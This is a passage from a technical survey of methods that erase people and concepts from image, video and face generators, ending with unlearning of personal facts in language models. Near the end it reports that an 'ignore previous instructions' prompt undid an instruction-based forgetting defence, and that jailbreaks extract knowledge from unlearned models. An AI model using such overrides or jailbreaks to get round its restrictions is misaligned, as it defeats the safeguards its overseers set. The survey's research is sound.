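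Researchers disagree about whether the text encoder is the right place to edit. Jiang and colleagues argue that edits there only break the link between words and pictures, because the denoising network can still draw the target. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* cites earlier work in which edits to the text encoder resisted adversarial prompts best. Both can be true, because an edit to the text encoder may work against many unusual prompts but not against someone who replaces the encoder.

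### A detector for 50 celebrities

Interpret-then-Deactivate (ItD), from the zero-shot classifier paper, also works in the text encoder but edits only some prompts. To erase "Bill Clinton", it lists the strongest features of the two words, then removes any that are also among the strongest for a retained concept, in this case 100 other celebrities and 1,000 ordinary captions. It multiplies the features left on the list by a negative number and rebuilds the embedding. To erase several people, it combines their lists without further training.

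Rebuilding an embedding introduces small errors even if none of the target's features are present. ItD therefore measures the difference between the original and rebuilt embeddings to decide whether the prompt contains a target. If there is no target, ItD uses the original embedding. The formula in the paper treats a small difference as the sign of a target, which is probably a misprint. ItD alters only the features of targets, so targets should show the larger difference.

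The main test erased 50 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of pictures in which GIPHY's detector recognised the person, and the Fréchet distance for 10,000 prompts that users wrote for Stable Diffusion. The CPE method trains a separate module for each target.

| Method | Erased people | Retained people | Distance on users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 90.2% | 87.0% | 8.6 |
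| ESD-x | 7.3% | 10.4% | 9.5 |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% | 11.1 |
| CPE | 0.4% | 88.3% | 4.2 |
| ItD | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.9 |

The detector recognised the retained people exactly as often as in the unedited model. ItD's classifier probably let all those prompts through, so the pictures were the same as before. This is an easy test for ItD, because the names of the 100 retained people were used to train the autoencoder and select the features. The users' prompts are better evidence because they were used for neither. The test didn't include celebrities who were on neither list, who would be the hardest case for the classifier.

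The classifier also makes ItD resemble a name filter inside the text encoder. Anyone with the model's files could remove it.

### Counterfactual Feature Steering: choosing a direction

*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) addresses both weaknesses of Concept Steerers. Its method, CFS, searches for features specific to one person and subtracts only as much of them as the prompt contains. It attaches an autoencoder to the ninth of the text encoder's twelve layers. Training took about two hours and used 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities.

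For each target, CFS compares the prompts that contain the name with all the others. It scores feature i by

S_i = mean_t( μᶠ − λ_r μʳ ) / [ mean_t( σᶠ + σʳ ) + ε ]

where μᶠ and μʳ are the feature's average strengths at word position t with and without the name, and σᶠ and σʳ are the standard deviations. The means run over all positions except padding. The weight λ_r is 0.1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A feature scores high if it is strong when the name is present and varies little within each group of prompts.

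With such a small λ_r, features that have nothing to do with the person can score high too. Suppose that a feature for Musk averages 2 with the name and 0.1 without it, and that the standard deviations add up to 0.8. Its score is about 2.5. A feature for "portrait" that averages 2 in both groups, with the same deviations, scores 2.25. This does little harm, because the next step uses the difference between the two averages:

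d_t = μᶠ_t − μʳ_t,  u_t = d_t / ‖d_t‖

Here μᶠ_t and μʳ_t are the vectors of average strengths at position t. CFS keeps the 48 features with the highest scores and sets the other entries of d_t to zero. The portrait feature contributes 2 − 2 = 0.

This may explain an odd result in Shivam and colleagues' tests with Elon Musk. With λ_r = 0.1, using 30 features had almost no effect, while 48 worked well. With λ_r = 1, which penalises shared features fully, 20 were enough but 10 were not. Removing Musk therefore seems to require suppressing more than ten features in this text encoder, compared with about two for an object in the part of the denoising network that SAeUron works on.

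Each position has its own direction because the name usually appears in similar places in the training prompts. If a user puts the name much later in a long prompt, the direction for that position may be based on few or no examples. The averages also exclude padding, so the end-of-text positions after the prompt apparently get no direction of their own, even though they can carry a second copy of the name.

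### Why the edit cannot overshoot

For each new prompt, CFS measures how far the features z_t lie from the average of the other prompts in the target's direction, and subtracts that amount or a fraction of it:

α_t = max( (z_t − μʳ_t)·u_t, 0 )

z′_t = z_t − β α_t u_t,  with β between 0 and 1

Suppose there are only two features, with u_t = (0.6, 0.8), μʳ_t = (1, 1) and z_t = (3, 2). The difference z_t − μʳ_t is (2, 1), the same as the activation in the CASteer example, so the alignment α_t is again 2. With β = 1, the new features are (1.8, 0.4), and their alignment, measured from the average, is zero. With β = 0.5, the alignment would be 1.

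In general, the edit can't make a positive alignment negative as long as β is at most 1. Let q be the original alignment, (z_t − μʳ_t)·u_t. Since u_t has length one, the edit leaves an alignment of q − β max(q, 0). If q is positive, this equals (1 − β)q, which is never negative for such β. If q is zero or negative, nothing changes. By contrast, subtracting a fixed five units from every prompt's alignment would take the example from 2 to −3.

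CASteer's rule with clipping has the same form, except that it measures alignment from zero instead of from an average and usually sets β to 2, which overshoots on purpose.

CFS then translates the change back into the text encoder's own activation h_t:

h′_t = h_t − β α_t W_dec u_t

The method decodes only the change, so it doesn't add the autoencoder's reconstruction errors to the activations. If a position has no alignment with the target, its activation stays unchanged. The edit is made once per prompt, and generation took 9.50 seconds per image, compared with 9.52 for the unedited model and 15.75 for SAeUron.

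The guarantee applies only to the chosen direction in feature space. A small change may still have unexpected effects in the three remaining layers of the text encoder and in the denoising network that follows. Shivam and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't guarantee that other people stay the same.

### Eight targets and their neighbours

The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and eight targets: the politicians Joe Biden and Barack Obama, the technology executives Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and the actors Scarlett Johansson and Bradley Cooper. For each target, Shivam and colleagues chose four similar people as neighbours. Musk's were Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Tim Cook. They also used nine prompts without names, such as "businessman", to test for wider damage.

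All three scores measure how much the target is erased minus the damage to other outputs, so higher is better. AWUS is the average relative fall in CLIP score for the target's prompts, minus the average fall for the neighbours and the prompts without names. FaceAWUS uses ArcFace to compare faces with those in the same pictures from the unedited model, and subtracts the change in the neighbours' faces from the change in the target's. The LPIPS gap does the same for overall appearance, but also subtracts the change for prompts without names.

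The comparison methods were SAeUron, Concept Steerers, UCE, ESD, SLD and One-Step. The last two act during generation. SLD changes the guidance, and One-Step subtracts a fixed average vector in the denoising network.

| Method | AWUS | FaceAWUS | LPIPS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 0.296 | 0.636 | 0.402 |
| UCE | 0.198 | 0.543 | 0.163 |
| SAeUron | 0.233 | 0.300 | 0.108 |
| ESD | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.051 |
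| One-Step | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.033 |
| SLD | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.022 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.279 | −0.077 | 0.038 |

CFS leads because it affects other people less, not because it erases more. At full strength, it lowered CLIP scores by 30.6% for targets and 1.1% for everything else. ESD lowered them by 39.4% and 13.2%, and Concept Steerers by 47.9% and 44.7%. Concept Steerers also had a negative FaceAWUS, which means it changed the neighbours' faces more than the targets', as one might expect from a method that also subtracts shared features.

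The comparison has some gaps. Shivam and colleagues set each adjustable competing method to the strength with the best AWUS, so a different strength might have improved that method's face score. They chose CFS's settings in tests on Musk, who is also one of the eight targets. They did not compare CFS with MACE or ItD, which both did well in tests with many celebrities.

The choice of neighbours also matters. In the text encoder, the person closest to Barack Obama is Michelle Obama, who shares his surname. Her cosine similarity to him is 0.574, compared with 0.394 for Biden. But she was not among the four neighbours in the test, which were Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln. The test did include Messi and Ronaldo, and Shivam and colleagues warn that their directions overlap enough for erasing one to affect the other.

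### What happened to the faces

A separate ArcFace test compared faces generated before and after the edit from the same prompt and starting noise. The average similarity was 0.160 for targets and 0.760 for neighbours, so the edit removed most of the targets' likeness but preserved most of the neighbours'.

ArcFace detected no face in 20.8% of the edited pictures of targets and 3.4% of those of neighbours. The averages are based on 38 comparisons for targets and 56 for neighbours, which is consistent with about 10 failures among 48 pictures of targets and 2 among 58 of neighbours. The edit may therefore have spoiled or removed the target's face in roughly a fifth of cases, instead of replacing it with another one.

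The comparison pictures were generated by the unedited model, not taken from photographs of the real people. For some people, that model draws a rather different face each time. Across three prompt templates, the similarity between its pictures of the same person ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the person. For people at the low end, a score of 0.160 after the edit is little evidence that the edit worked, because the unedited model didn't draw them consistently either. Most of the targets were between 0.45 and 0.66, and for them the drop is stronger evidence.

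CFS also responds to descriptions. The prompt "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal α that Musk's name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%, while the signal for Bill Gates stayed low. The text encoder evidently connects these phrases with Musk, and CFS can subtract what it detects. Shivam and colleagues show an image generated from the Tesla prompt in which Musk no longer appears, but they don't report how often the method removes him.

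### Do the sparse features help?

The same bounded subtraction can be applied directly to the text encoder's activations, without an autoencoder. Shivam and colleagues tried both versions with the same targets, prompts and starting noise.

| Measure | With sparse features | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fall in CLIP score for targets | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| Relative fall for everything else | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
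| AWUS | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| Similarity of neighbours' faces to the originals | 0.848 | 0.722 |

The simpler version erased slightly more and scored better on AWUS, which the paper introduces as its main measure. Most of the method's success therefore seems to come from measuring how much of the target is present and subtracting no more than that. The main argument for sparse features is that they preserved noticeably more of the neighbours' likeness. This is an advantage if the aim is to erase Musk and spare Zuckerberg, but the paper gives no margin of error for the difference.

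Shivam and colleagues designed CFS for hosted models and state that it doesn't resist users who control the serving code, since they can leave out the subtraction. A hosting provider needs to store only about 925 kilobytes of averages for each additional person, as long as the autoencoder has learned useful features for that person.

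## Joint-attention, video and face-conditioned models

Nearly all the results so far come from Stable Diffusion, where the prompt influences the image through cross-attention. Flux, a family of image models that Black Forest Labs released in 2024, has no separate cross-attention layer. Video models add connections between frames, and some face generators take a photograph instead of a name. An edit has to act in a different place in each of these models.

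### What is different about Flux

Flux is a transformer that processes words and image patches together. Its joint attention combines the queries, keys and values of both in a single calculation, so each patch attends to the words and to other patches, and the words also attend to the patches. The 19 "double-stream" blocks keep separate weights for text and image and connect the two only through attention, while the "single-stream" blocks use the same weights for both.

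Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name the lack of a cross-attention layer as the first obstacle to reusing older methods in *EraseAnything++*. In Stable Diffusion, the embedding of "Pitt" is the same in every layer and at every step, so UCE can solve for a matrix that maps it to a new output. In Flux, every block updates the text as well as the image. The vector for "Pitt" therefore changes from block to block and depends on the picture, so a matrix calculated for one version may not work for the next.

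The name also influences the image in a second way. As *SHIFT* describes, CLIP summarises the whole prompt in one vector, which Flux combines with the noise level and uses to adjust its blocks. If an edit only changes how patches attend to the name, the name can still influence the image through this vector.

The detailed text embeddings come from another encoder, T5, whose output is about 18 times as large as CLIP's. Fan and colleagues found that similarity between T5 embeddings is a poor measure of which words are related. For example, the closest matches for "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Methods that use similarity to choose which concepts to retain can't rely on such matches.

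Fan and colleagues measured the effect of these differences by trying to remove nudity. In pictures generated from 4,703 prompts, a detector found 605 exposed body parts with the unedited Flux.1 [dev], the version of the model that uses more sampling steps, and 506 after ESD-x. UCE reduced the number to 173, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 30.9 to 24.6, so much of the reduction came with a general decline in the model's pictures.

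### Attention training in EraseAnything++

Joint attention still produces an attention map for each word. Fan and colleagues first set the target word's attention weights to zero. This erased "soccer", but the misspelling "soccerrs" brought it back, and "Nikke" brought back Nike.

Their full method trains a LoRA instead. It adapts ESD to flow matching, the training method behind Flux. A noisy latent lies on a straight line between the clean latent x₀ and pure noise x₁:

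z_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, the direction of the straight line from x₀ to x₁, instead of the noise. The ESD target has the same form as before, but uses velocities in place of noise predictions. A second loss adds up the attention weights for the target's tokens, much as Forget-Me-Not does. The program also shuffles the words of the training prompts so that the edit doesn't depend on the name's position.

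Two more losses protect other concepts. One keeps the velocities for retained prompts unchanged. The other moves the target's attention features towards those of unrelated concepts, which GPT-4o selects, and away from those of its synonyms. Leaving out the synonyms raised the number of exposed body parts from 182 to 251. Using synonyms may help less with people, because names such as "Brad Pitt" have no dictionary synonyms.

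Erasure and preservation often require opposite changes to the weights. Let g_e and g_p be the gradients of the erasure and preservation losses. The method derives its update from

d = g_e + λ g_p,  λ = max( (−g_p·g_e − ε) / ‖g_p‖², 0 )

where ε is the harm to retained concepts that each step may cause. Suppose g_e = (1, 0), g_p = (−0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.05. Following g_e alone would raise the preservation loss at a rate of 0.6. The formula gives λ = 0.55 and d = (0.67, 0.44), which raises it at a rate of only 0.05. To save computation, the actual training estimates λ from recent changes in the preservation loss.

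Fan and colleagues tested this on 100 celebrities whom Flux.1 [dev] draws accurately, erasing 50 and retaining the other 50. The table gives CLIP scores, where a lower score for the erased group means stronger erasure.

| Training | Erased people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure losses only | 19.2 | 23.5 |
| All losses, fixed low weight on preservation | 18.5 | 22.5 |
| All losses, fixed high weight on preservation | 28.6 | 28.9 |
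| Full method | 20.1 | 28.2 |

The full method erased almost as strongly as the erasure losses alone and did far less damage. But the test used no face recogniser, so it could have missed a partial likeness, and it didn't compare the method with other erasure methods. The only other measurement on a real person in Flux so far is the small push-pull trial with Barack Obama.

The LoRA changes only the matrices that compute queries and keys for the text. It leaves the value matrices unchanged, so the edit has the same weakness as Forget-Me-Not and looks more like suppression than removal.

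### Training with rewards

*FlowErase-RL* trains the model on scores for its pictures instead of specifying what the network should predict. For each prompt, the model generates a group of pictures, a program scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For objects and styles, the score is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the prompt with the target removed. Training alternates between this erasure reward and a reward for unrelated prompts, and spends more time on the second when erasure is going well. In Flux.1 [schnell], a faster version of Flux.1 that needs as few as four steps, erased objects still appeared in 0.8% of pictures and other objects in 98.1%.

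Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FlowErase-OPD*, extend this to 12 targets. They train a separate model to erase each target, then train a single LoRA to imitate all 12 models. The LoRA model generates its own pictures and learns at each step to do what the model for that target would do from the same point. For ordinary captions, it learns from the original model instead. On the nudity prompts, the number of exposed body parts fell from 602 to 66. Reward training on all 12 targets at once reduced it only to 168 and badly damaged ordinary pictures.

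Neither study erased people, which would require a different reward. If the target is Brad Pitt, the prompt without the target might be "a photo of a man". A perfect likeness of Pitt also matches that prompt, so the reward would barely discourage it. A provider could add a face recogniser's score to the reward, but the model might then learn to produce faces that still look like Pitt and that the recogniser misses.

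### Steering after the whole block

CASteer subtracts a direction from the output of cross-attention, so it needs a new location in Flux. *SHIFT* steers the text as it leaves each double-stream block. A block adds an update to the text that enters it:

output = input + update

Correcting only the update to the text's activation leaves in place the information about the name that the input already contained. Suppose that, for one number in the activation, the input is 5 and the update is 3 with the name in the prompt, so the output is 8. Without the name, the input is 2 and the update is 1, so the output is 3. Changing only the update from 3 to 1 gives an output of 5 + 1 = 6, which is still 3 too high. Correcting the output instead, by subtracting the difference between the two outputs (8 − 3 = 5), gives 3.

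The correction is exact only for the pair of prompts that produced it. In practice, *SHIFT* averages the differences over 20 pairs for a character or object, so other prompts get an approximate correction. It stores a separate direction for each text position and also steers CLIP's summary vector, which closes the second route.

An experiment with Snoopy in Flux.1 [schnell] supports steering the whole block's output rather than the text output of joint attention. Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 28.0 to 18.7 with the whole block's output and to 18.6 with the text output. But steering the whole block's output changed other characters less, with a Fréchet distance of 40 instead of 74 for Pikachu and 47 instead of 63 for SpongeBob.

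Two checks set the strength for each prompt. A small classifier estimates whether the activations still contain the target, and a gate compares the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the target. The gate reaches its maximum at a similarity of 0.15, so it treats all higher similarities the same. The gate worked for cartoon characters. With Snoopy as the target, it opened fully on only 1.5% of prompts for the five retained concepts. It could fail for people, because the names of Obama and Biden have a similarity well above 0.15 in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, although the two scales may differ.

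*SHIFT* doesn't report results for the likeness of any named person. Its targets include nudity and other unsafe content, characters, artistic styles and small features of a face or outfit. The small features were hard to suppress. Even at the strongest setting, the share of pictures with glasses fell only from 93% to 52%, and the share with smiles from 72% to 47%. Erasing a person means changing many such details at once, so the strong results on characters such as Snoopy may not carry over to people.

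Directions calculated on Flux.1 [schnell] also worked on Flux.1 [dev], leaving 156 exposed body parts, compared with 152 for directions calculated on [dev] itself. A provider could therefore prepare an edit with less compute by using [schnell], the faster model. *SHIFT* is meant for hosted models and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Editing the velocity

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, avoid the question of where to edit inside the network by changing its final prediction. Let v be the velocity that carries a noisy latent towards a picture. At each step, their method (DVE) calculates v for the user's prompt, for the target ("Brad Pitt") and for an anchor ("a man"). The difference

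Δv = v_anchor − v_target

points from the target towards the anchor. DVE then measures how far the user's velocity points along this direction:

s = v_user · Δv / ‖Δv‖

A strongly negative s means that the picture is heading towards the target. If s is below a threshold τ, DVE changes the velocity to

v_user + γ(τ − s) Δv / ‖Δv‖

where γ is the strength. With γ = 1 and τ = 0, this cancels the velocity's component towards the target, just as CASteer does for activations with β = 1. The experiments use γ = 3, which overshoots on purpose, and τ = −15, which leaves prompts with only a weak signal unchanged.

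With the threshold, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 30.9 to 30.0, and the number of exposed body parts fell from 605 to 146. When Zhang and colleagues added the difference at every step, whatever the prompt, the CLIP score fell to 24.8. In a test with 12 kinds of object in Flux.1 [dev], a classifier recognised the erased object in 3.3% of pictures and other objects in 86.3%, compared with 88.3% for the unedited model.

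*FlowErase-RL*, which shares several authors with the DVE paper, reports much worse preservation for DVE on Flux.1 [schnell]. Erased objects appeared in 3.8% of pictures, but objects meant to be retained appeared in only 19.4%. A threshold of −15 may suit one model and not the other, since the size of s depends on the velocities a model produces.

The main experiments cover nudity, objects and the styles of three painters, not the faces of named people. The full method needs three predictions per step and takes 16.4 seconds per picture instead of 5.5. One shortcut, correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps, reduces this to 8.6 seconds and worked fairly well for nudity. But if a face becomes recognizable late in the run, the uncorrected later steps could restore it.

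### People who return in later frames

Video models generate many frames together and use temporal attention to share information between them. This keeps a person's face and clothes consistent, but it can also spread a trace of an erased person from one frame to the rest. An edit that works on the opening frame may fail later in the clip, for example when someone who was facing away turns towards the camera.

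Fan and colleagues measured how often a removed target reappears later in a clip from the video model Open-Sora, though they tested nudity and objects rather than specific people. Among videos in which the target was absent from the first 10% of frames, they counted how many showed it later. When they trained only on the first frame, nudity returned in 23.6% of these videos and objects in 24.4%. Applying the same losses across all frames reduced the figures to 7.2% and 6.7%. Checking only the start of each clip would miss these cases.

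A method can also seem successful because it suppresses motion. VideoEraser, an earlier method, kept nudity out partly by producing nearly still videos. Only 19% of its videos showed real movement, compared with 58% for the unedited model.

*EraseSAE*, from September 2026, has results for real people. Its sparse autoencoder has two branches, one for the general scene and one with a separate set of features for each target. A feature counts as specific to Donald Trump, for instance, only if it responds more strongly to him than to the background or to any other target. During generation, these features mark the area M where the person appears, and the method applies

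ε̂ = ε_target − s · (ε_target − ε_safe) ⊙ M

where ε_target is the prediction for the user's prompt, ε_safe the prediction for a harmless alternative and s the strength. With s = 1, the marked area gets the safe prediction and the rest of the frame stays the same. The program recalculates the area at every denoising step and for every frame, so it can follow a moving face.

The features therefore locate the target but don't change it directly, much as Cassano and colleagues recommend for still images. When *EraseSAE* subtracted the features themselves to remove nudity from HunyuanVideo's output, 51.3% of the output still showed nudity, compared with 7.1% for the method above.

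The celebrity test used Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift, with 200 prompts each. GIPHY's detector recognised the erased person at an average rate of 19.2% in HunyuanVideo, down from 67.1% in the unedited model. In CogVideoX, the rate fell from 63.4% to 8.0%. The detector recognised the other four people at rates of 61.5% in HunyuanVideo and 58.6% in CogVideoX, slightly below the rates for the unedited models.

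Nearly one in five attempts in HunyuanVideo still produced the person. The retained people were also easy to preserve, because each had their own features in the autoencoder. The test included no celebrities outside the five, and it didn't measure whether an erased person came back later in a clip.

### Generators that take a face

Arc2Face is a version of Stable Diffusion that takes an ArcFace vector from a photograph in place of a written description. Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, tried to make it forget people by changing this vector before generation:

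A(x) = normalise( x + U(Dx) )

Here x is the face vector, and D and U are thin matrices with 8,192 trained numbers in total. Training moves the erased person's vectors towards those of a replacement person and keeps everyone else's in place.

In August 2026, Tok asked how similar the replacement should be to the erased person. A close match seems attractive because the vector has to move less, and an earlier method, PIU, chooses its replacements that way. The experiment used the 30 people in a celebrity dataset who had the closest lookalikes, about 0.5% of those eligible. For each person, Tok tried four ways of choosing a replacement from the three most similar other people. A picture counted as a match for the erased person if they were the closest of seven candidates, with a similarity of at least 0.1465.

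| Replacement chosen | Similarity to erased person | Pictures that still match | People with no matches | Replacement recognised from own photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.87 | 51.9% | 9 of 30 | 53.9% |
| Random | 0.55 | 25.8% | 20 of 30 | 77.1% |
| Middle | 0.34 | 2.6% | 28 of 30 | 92.2% |
| Least similar | 0.29 | 0.0% | 30 of 30 | 94.3% |

The nearest replacement failed most often. The choice of replacement made no difference overall to retained people, who stayed recognisable in about 89% of pictures. A second recogniser, AdaFace, gave nearly the same results.

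Errors in the dataset may partly explain the failure. An average similarity of 0.87 is very high, given that Tok set the cut-off at 0.1465 so that only 1% of pairs of different people would exceed it. Some of the "nearest" people could be the same celebrity listed under a second label, in which case the method would have replaced a person with themselves.

The perfect score for the least similar replacement also depends on the matching rule. The typical picture had a similarity of 0.23 to the erased person, which is above the cut-off, but it didn't count as a match because it was even more similar to the replacement. If the pictures had been compared only with the erased person's photographs, more than half would have matched, so even with this replacement, they may look too much like the erased person for someone worried about lookalikes.

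Tok advises against using real people as replacements outside an experiment, since requests for the original person would then produce another real person's face. A synthetic face or a consenting volunteer's would be safer. The edit leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so anyone with the files can run the generator without it.

LEGATO and SUGAR address 3D-aware face generators, which turn a latent code into a face that can be viewed from several angles. These generators can reproduce a person without being given a name, because a program can search for the code that reproduces a given photograph. SUGAR learns a substitute code for each erased person, so that an attempt to reconstruct them gives a different, realistic face. It also uses a loss that protects other faces as more people are erased. LEGATO keeps the generator's weights fixed and adds small trainable modules that gradually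 move its internal features away from the person, following a differential equation. The step size controls the strength of forgetting, and a constraint keeps the path smooth to avoid a sudden collapse in quality. As with Tok's method, a user who has the files could leave out the added modules.

### When the user supplies a photograph

Blocking a name still helps when the name is all the user has. It stops the easiest requests for celebrities, but it has no effect on Arc2Face, which never receives a name. It also doesn't help most private individuals, because their names usually produce no likeness and their photographs are often easy to find.

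A face-conditioned generator is useful because it can draw people it has never seen, so it could still reproduce someone from a photograph even if their pictures were removed from its training data. The practical protection is therefore to refuse or redirect the request. A hosted provider can compare each uploaded face with a list of protected people, but it would have to store their face vectors and find a similarity cut-off that doesn't also block their lookalikes.

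## Language models: suppressing what is known about a person

Most methods for stopping a language model from reproducing facts about a person, such as a birthplace or an employer, change the model's activations or the weights that produce those activations. A low score on questions about the person can mean that the facts are gone or that the model has learned to decline to answer.

### How a model recalls a fact about someone

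A language model is a stack of layers, each of which adds two updates to the vector at every token position:

x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

Here x_i^ℓ is the vector for token i after layer ℓ. The attention update a_i^ℓ brings in information from earlier tokens. The update m_i^ℓ comes from a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. To complete "Joe Montana plays the sport of", the model has to move information from the name to the word "of", which only attention can do.

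Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information reaches the last position in a prompt by blocking attention to earlier words. They set chosen attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding softmax weights zero. They tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts it could complete correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in a band of middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which specify the fact needed about the subject, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about which fact is needed therefore seems to reach the last position before information from the name.

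By that point, the vector at the name's last token contains far more than the name. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items, then measured what share of them occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's initial embeddings, it was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. Most of this enrichment came from the MLPs in the early layers. Attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, then extracted the requested attribute in about 70% of cases.

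The roles of attention layers and MLPs in recalling facts vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at the name's last token. Editing early MLPs may therefore work less well in those models.

### Known and unknown names

Models also have a mechanism that affects whether they answer. In 2025, Anthropic published research on the internal workings of its model Claude. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" circuits can override this refusal. Claude initially declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but made things up when researchers injected signals of familiarity.

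A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of the papers from this research, gives Michael Jordan and Andrej Karpathy as examples. Features for Jordan inhibit the default refusal. Karpathy's name may also be familiar enough to inhibit it, even when the model lacks the facts to answer correctly.

A model's signal that a person is known can therefore be on when the model stores no facts about them, or off when it does. If an edit turns off this signal for Michael Jordan, the model may decline every question about him while its early layers still retrieve "basketball" from his name.

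### Moving a person's activations towards the unknown

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, use the model's existing ability to decline. Their method compares activations for two sets of prompts: the forget set, which concerns the target, and a reference set that the model already declines to answer. The reference prompts can be harmful requests or questions about invented things, such as the capital of a country that doesn't exist. The difference between the two averages is the unlearning vector:

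r = mean_ref(a) − mean_forget(a)

where a is the output of the MLP in one layer. Training then minimises

L = E_forget ‖a_new − (a + c·r)‖ + E_retain ‖a_new − a‖

where E is an average over prompts and a_new is the edited model's activation. The coefficient c, which *TULIP* (2026) includes in its statement of the method, sets the size of the shift. Shen and colleagues use the full vector, so c is 1. The second term keeps activations for retained prompts where they were.

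LUNAR usually changes only the last matrix in the MLP of a single middle layer. Shen and colleagues choose the layer by looking for responses that resemble an apology for lacking the information and don't give an irrelevant reason, such as danger. Finding the new matrix is a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution, much like UCE's in image models, but they use gradient training because inverting such a large matrix takes a lot of computation.

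Suppose questions about a person have an average activation of (3, 1) and questions about invented countries average (1, 4). The unlearning vector is (−2, 3). A question about the person's birthplace moves from (3.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 3.5), and one about their employer moves from (2.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 4.5). Both are now in the region where the model declines to answer, but the difference between them is still (1, −1). A perfectly trained LUNAR edit shifts all the target's activations by the same vector, so it preserves the differences between facts.

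Subtracting the vector doesn't bring the answers back, however. Shen and colleagues tried this on PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts, and measured word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was zero for Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B, and 0.16 for Qwen2-7B. They suggest that training never reaches the intended activations exactly, so subtraction doesn't restore the original ones. Skipping the edited layers gave overlaps of 0.12 to 0.15. Further training, which neither attack uses, is the more serious threat to this kind of edit.

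### Scrambling and projecting activations

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, pushes the target's activations towards a random direction instead of a meaningful one. Its loss is

L = Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α Σ ‖h_r(t) − h_r,old(t)‖²

where h(t) is the activation for token t in text about the target, u a random vector that stays fixed during training, and c its scale. The second sum covers retained text, and α sets how strongly the edit preserves it.

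If the first term reached zero, every token in text about the target would have the same activation in that layer. RMU would then destroy the differences between activations that LUNAR preserves, but the weights of other layers could still contain the facts. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that simple classifiers struggle to read the erased knowledge from an RMU model's activations, but users can extract it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

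*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), presented at the EMNLP conference, chooses directions with more care. It uses the features of a sparse autoencoder to find directions relevant to the target. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the part of an activation h outside them is

h_⊥ = h − U Uᵀ h

With a single direction, this projection is the same as CASteer's subtraction with β = 1 and no clipping. CASteer makes the change during generation, whereas the subspace method trains the model so that text about the target produces activations outside the relevant directions. The subspace method also confines the weight updates to those directions, which should limit the damage to other knowledge. Any facts about the target stored in directions the autoencoder misses would remain.

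### Refusing is different from not knowing

The simplest way to make a model act as if it had forgotten something is to add an instruction to the prompt, which leaves the model's weights and knowledge unchanged. *DUET* (2026) tested this with 500 questions about Harry Potter. Placing an instruction before each question lowered the model's score from 39.99 to 4.52, but adding a prompt to ignore previous instructions raised it to 37.62.

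*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the main benchmark for making models forget real people, covers 200 famous people whose Wikipedia pages get the most views. It has 13,131 test items about them. Some are fill-in-the-blank sentences, some are ordinary questions, and more than half are adversarial questions that use role play, other languages or similar tricks. Another 11,379 items test whether the model retains related knowledge. For example, a model made to forget Stephen King should no longer correctly answer who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still correctly answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

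The benchmark supplies only the person's name and the model, because a provider may not have the original training text. Jin and colleagues therefore had the model write texts about each person and used those for training. The table gives average results for 100 people, erased one at a time from LLaMA3-Instruct 8B. The scores measure overlap with the correct answers, so lower is better in the first three columns and higher in the last.

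| Method | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial questions | Neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instruction to forget | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Activation steering | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 42.6 |
| Training to refuse | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce text about the person. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a version of gradient ascent meant to avoid ruining the model.

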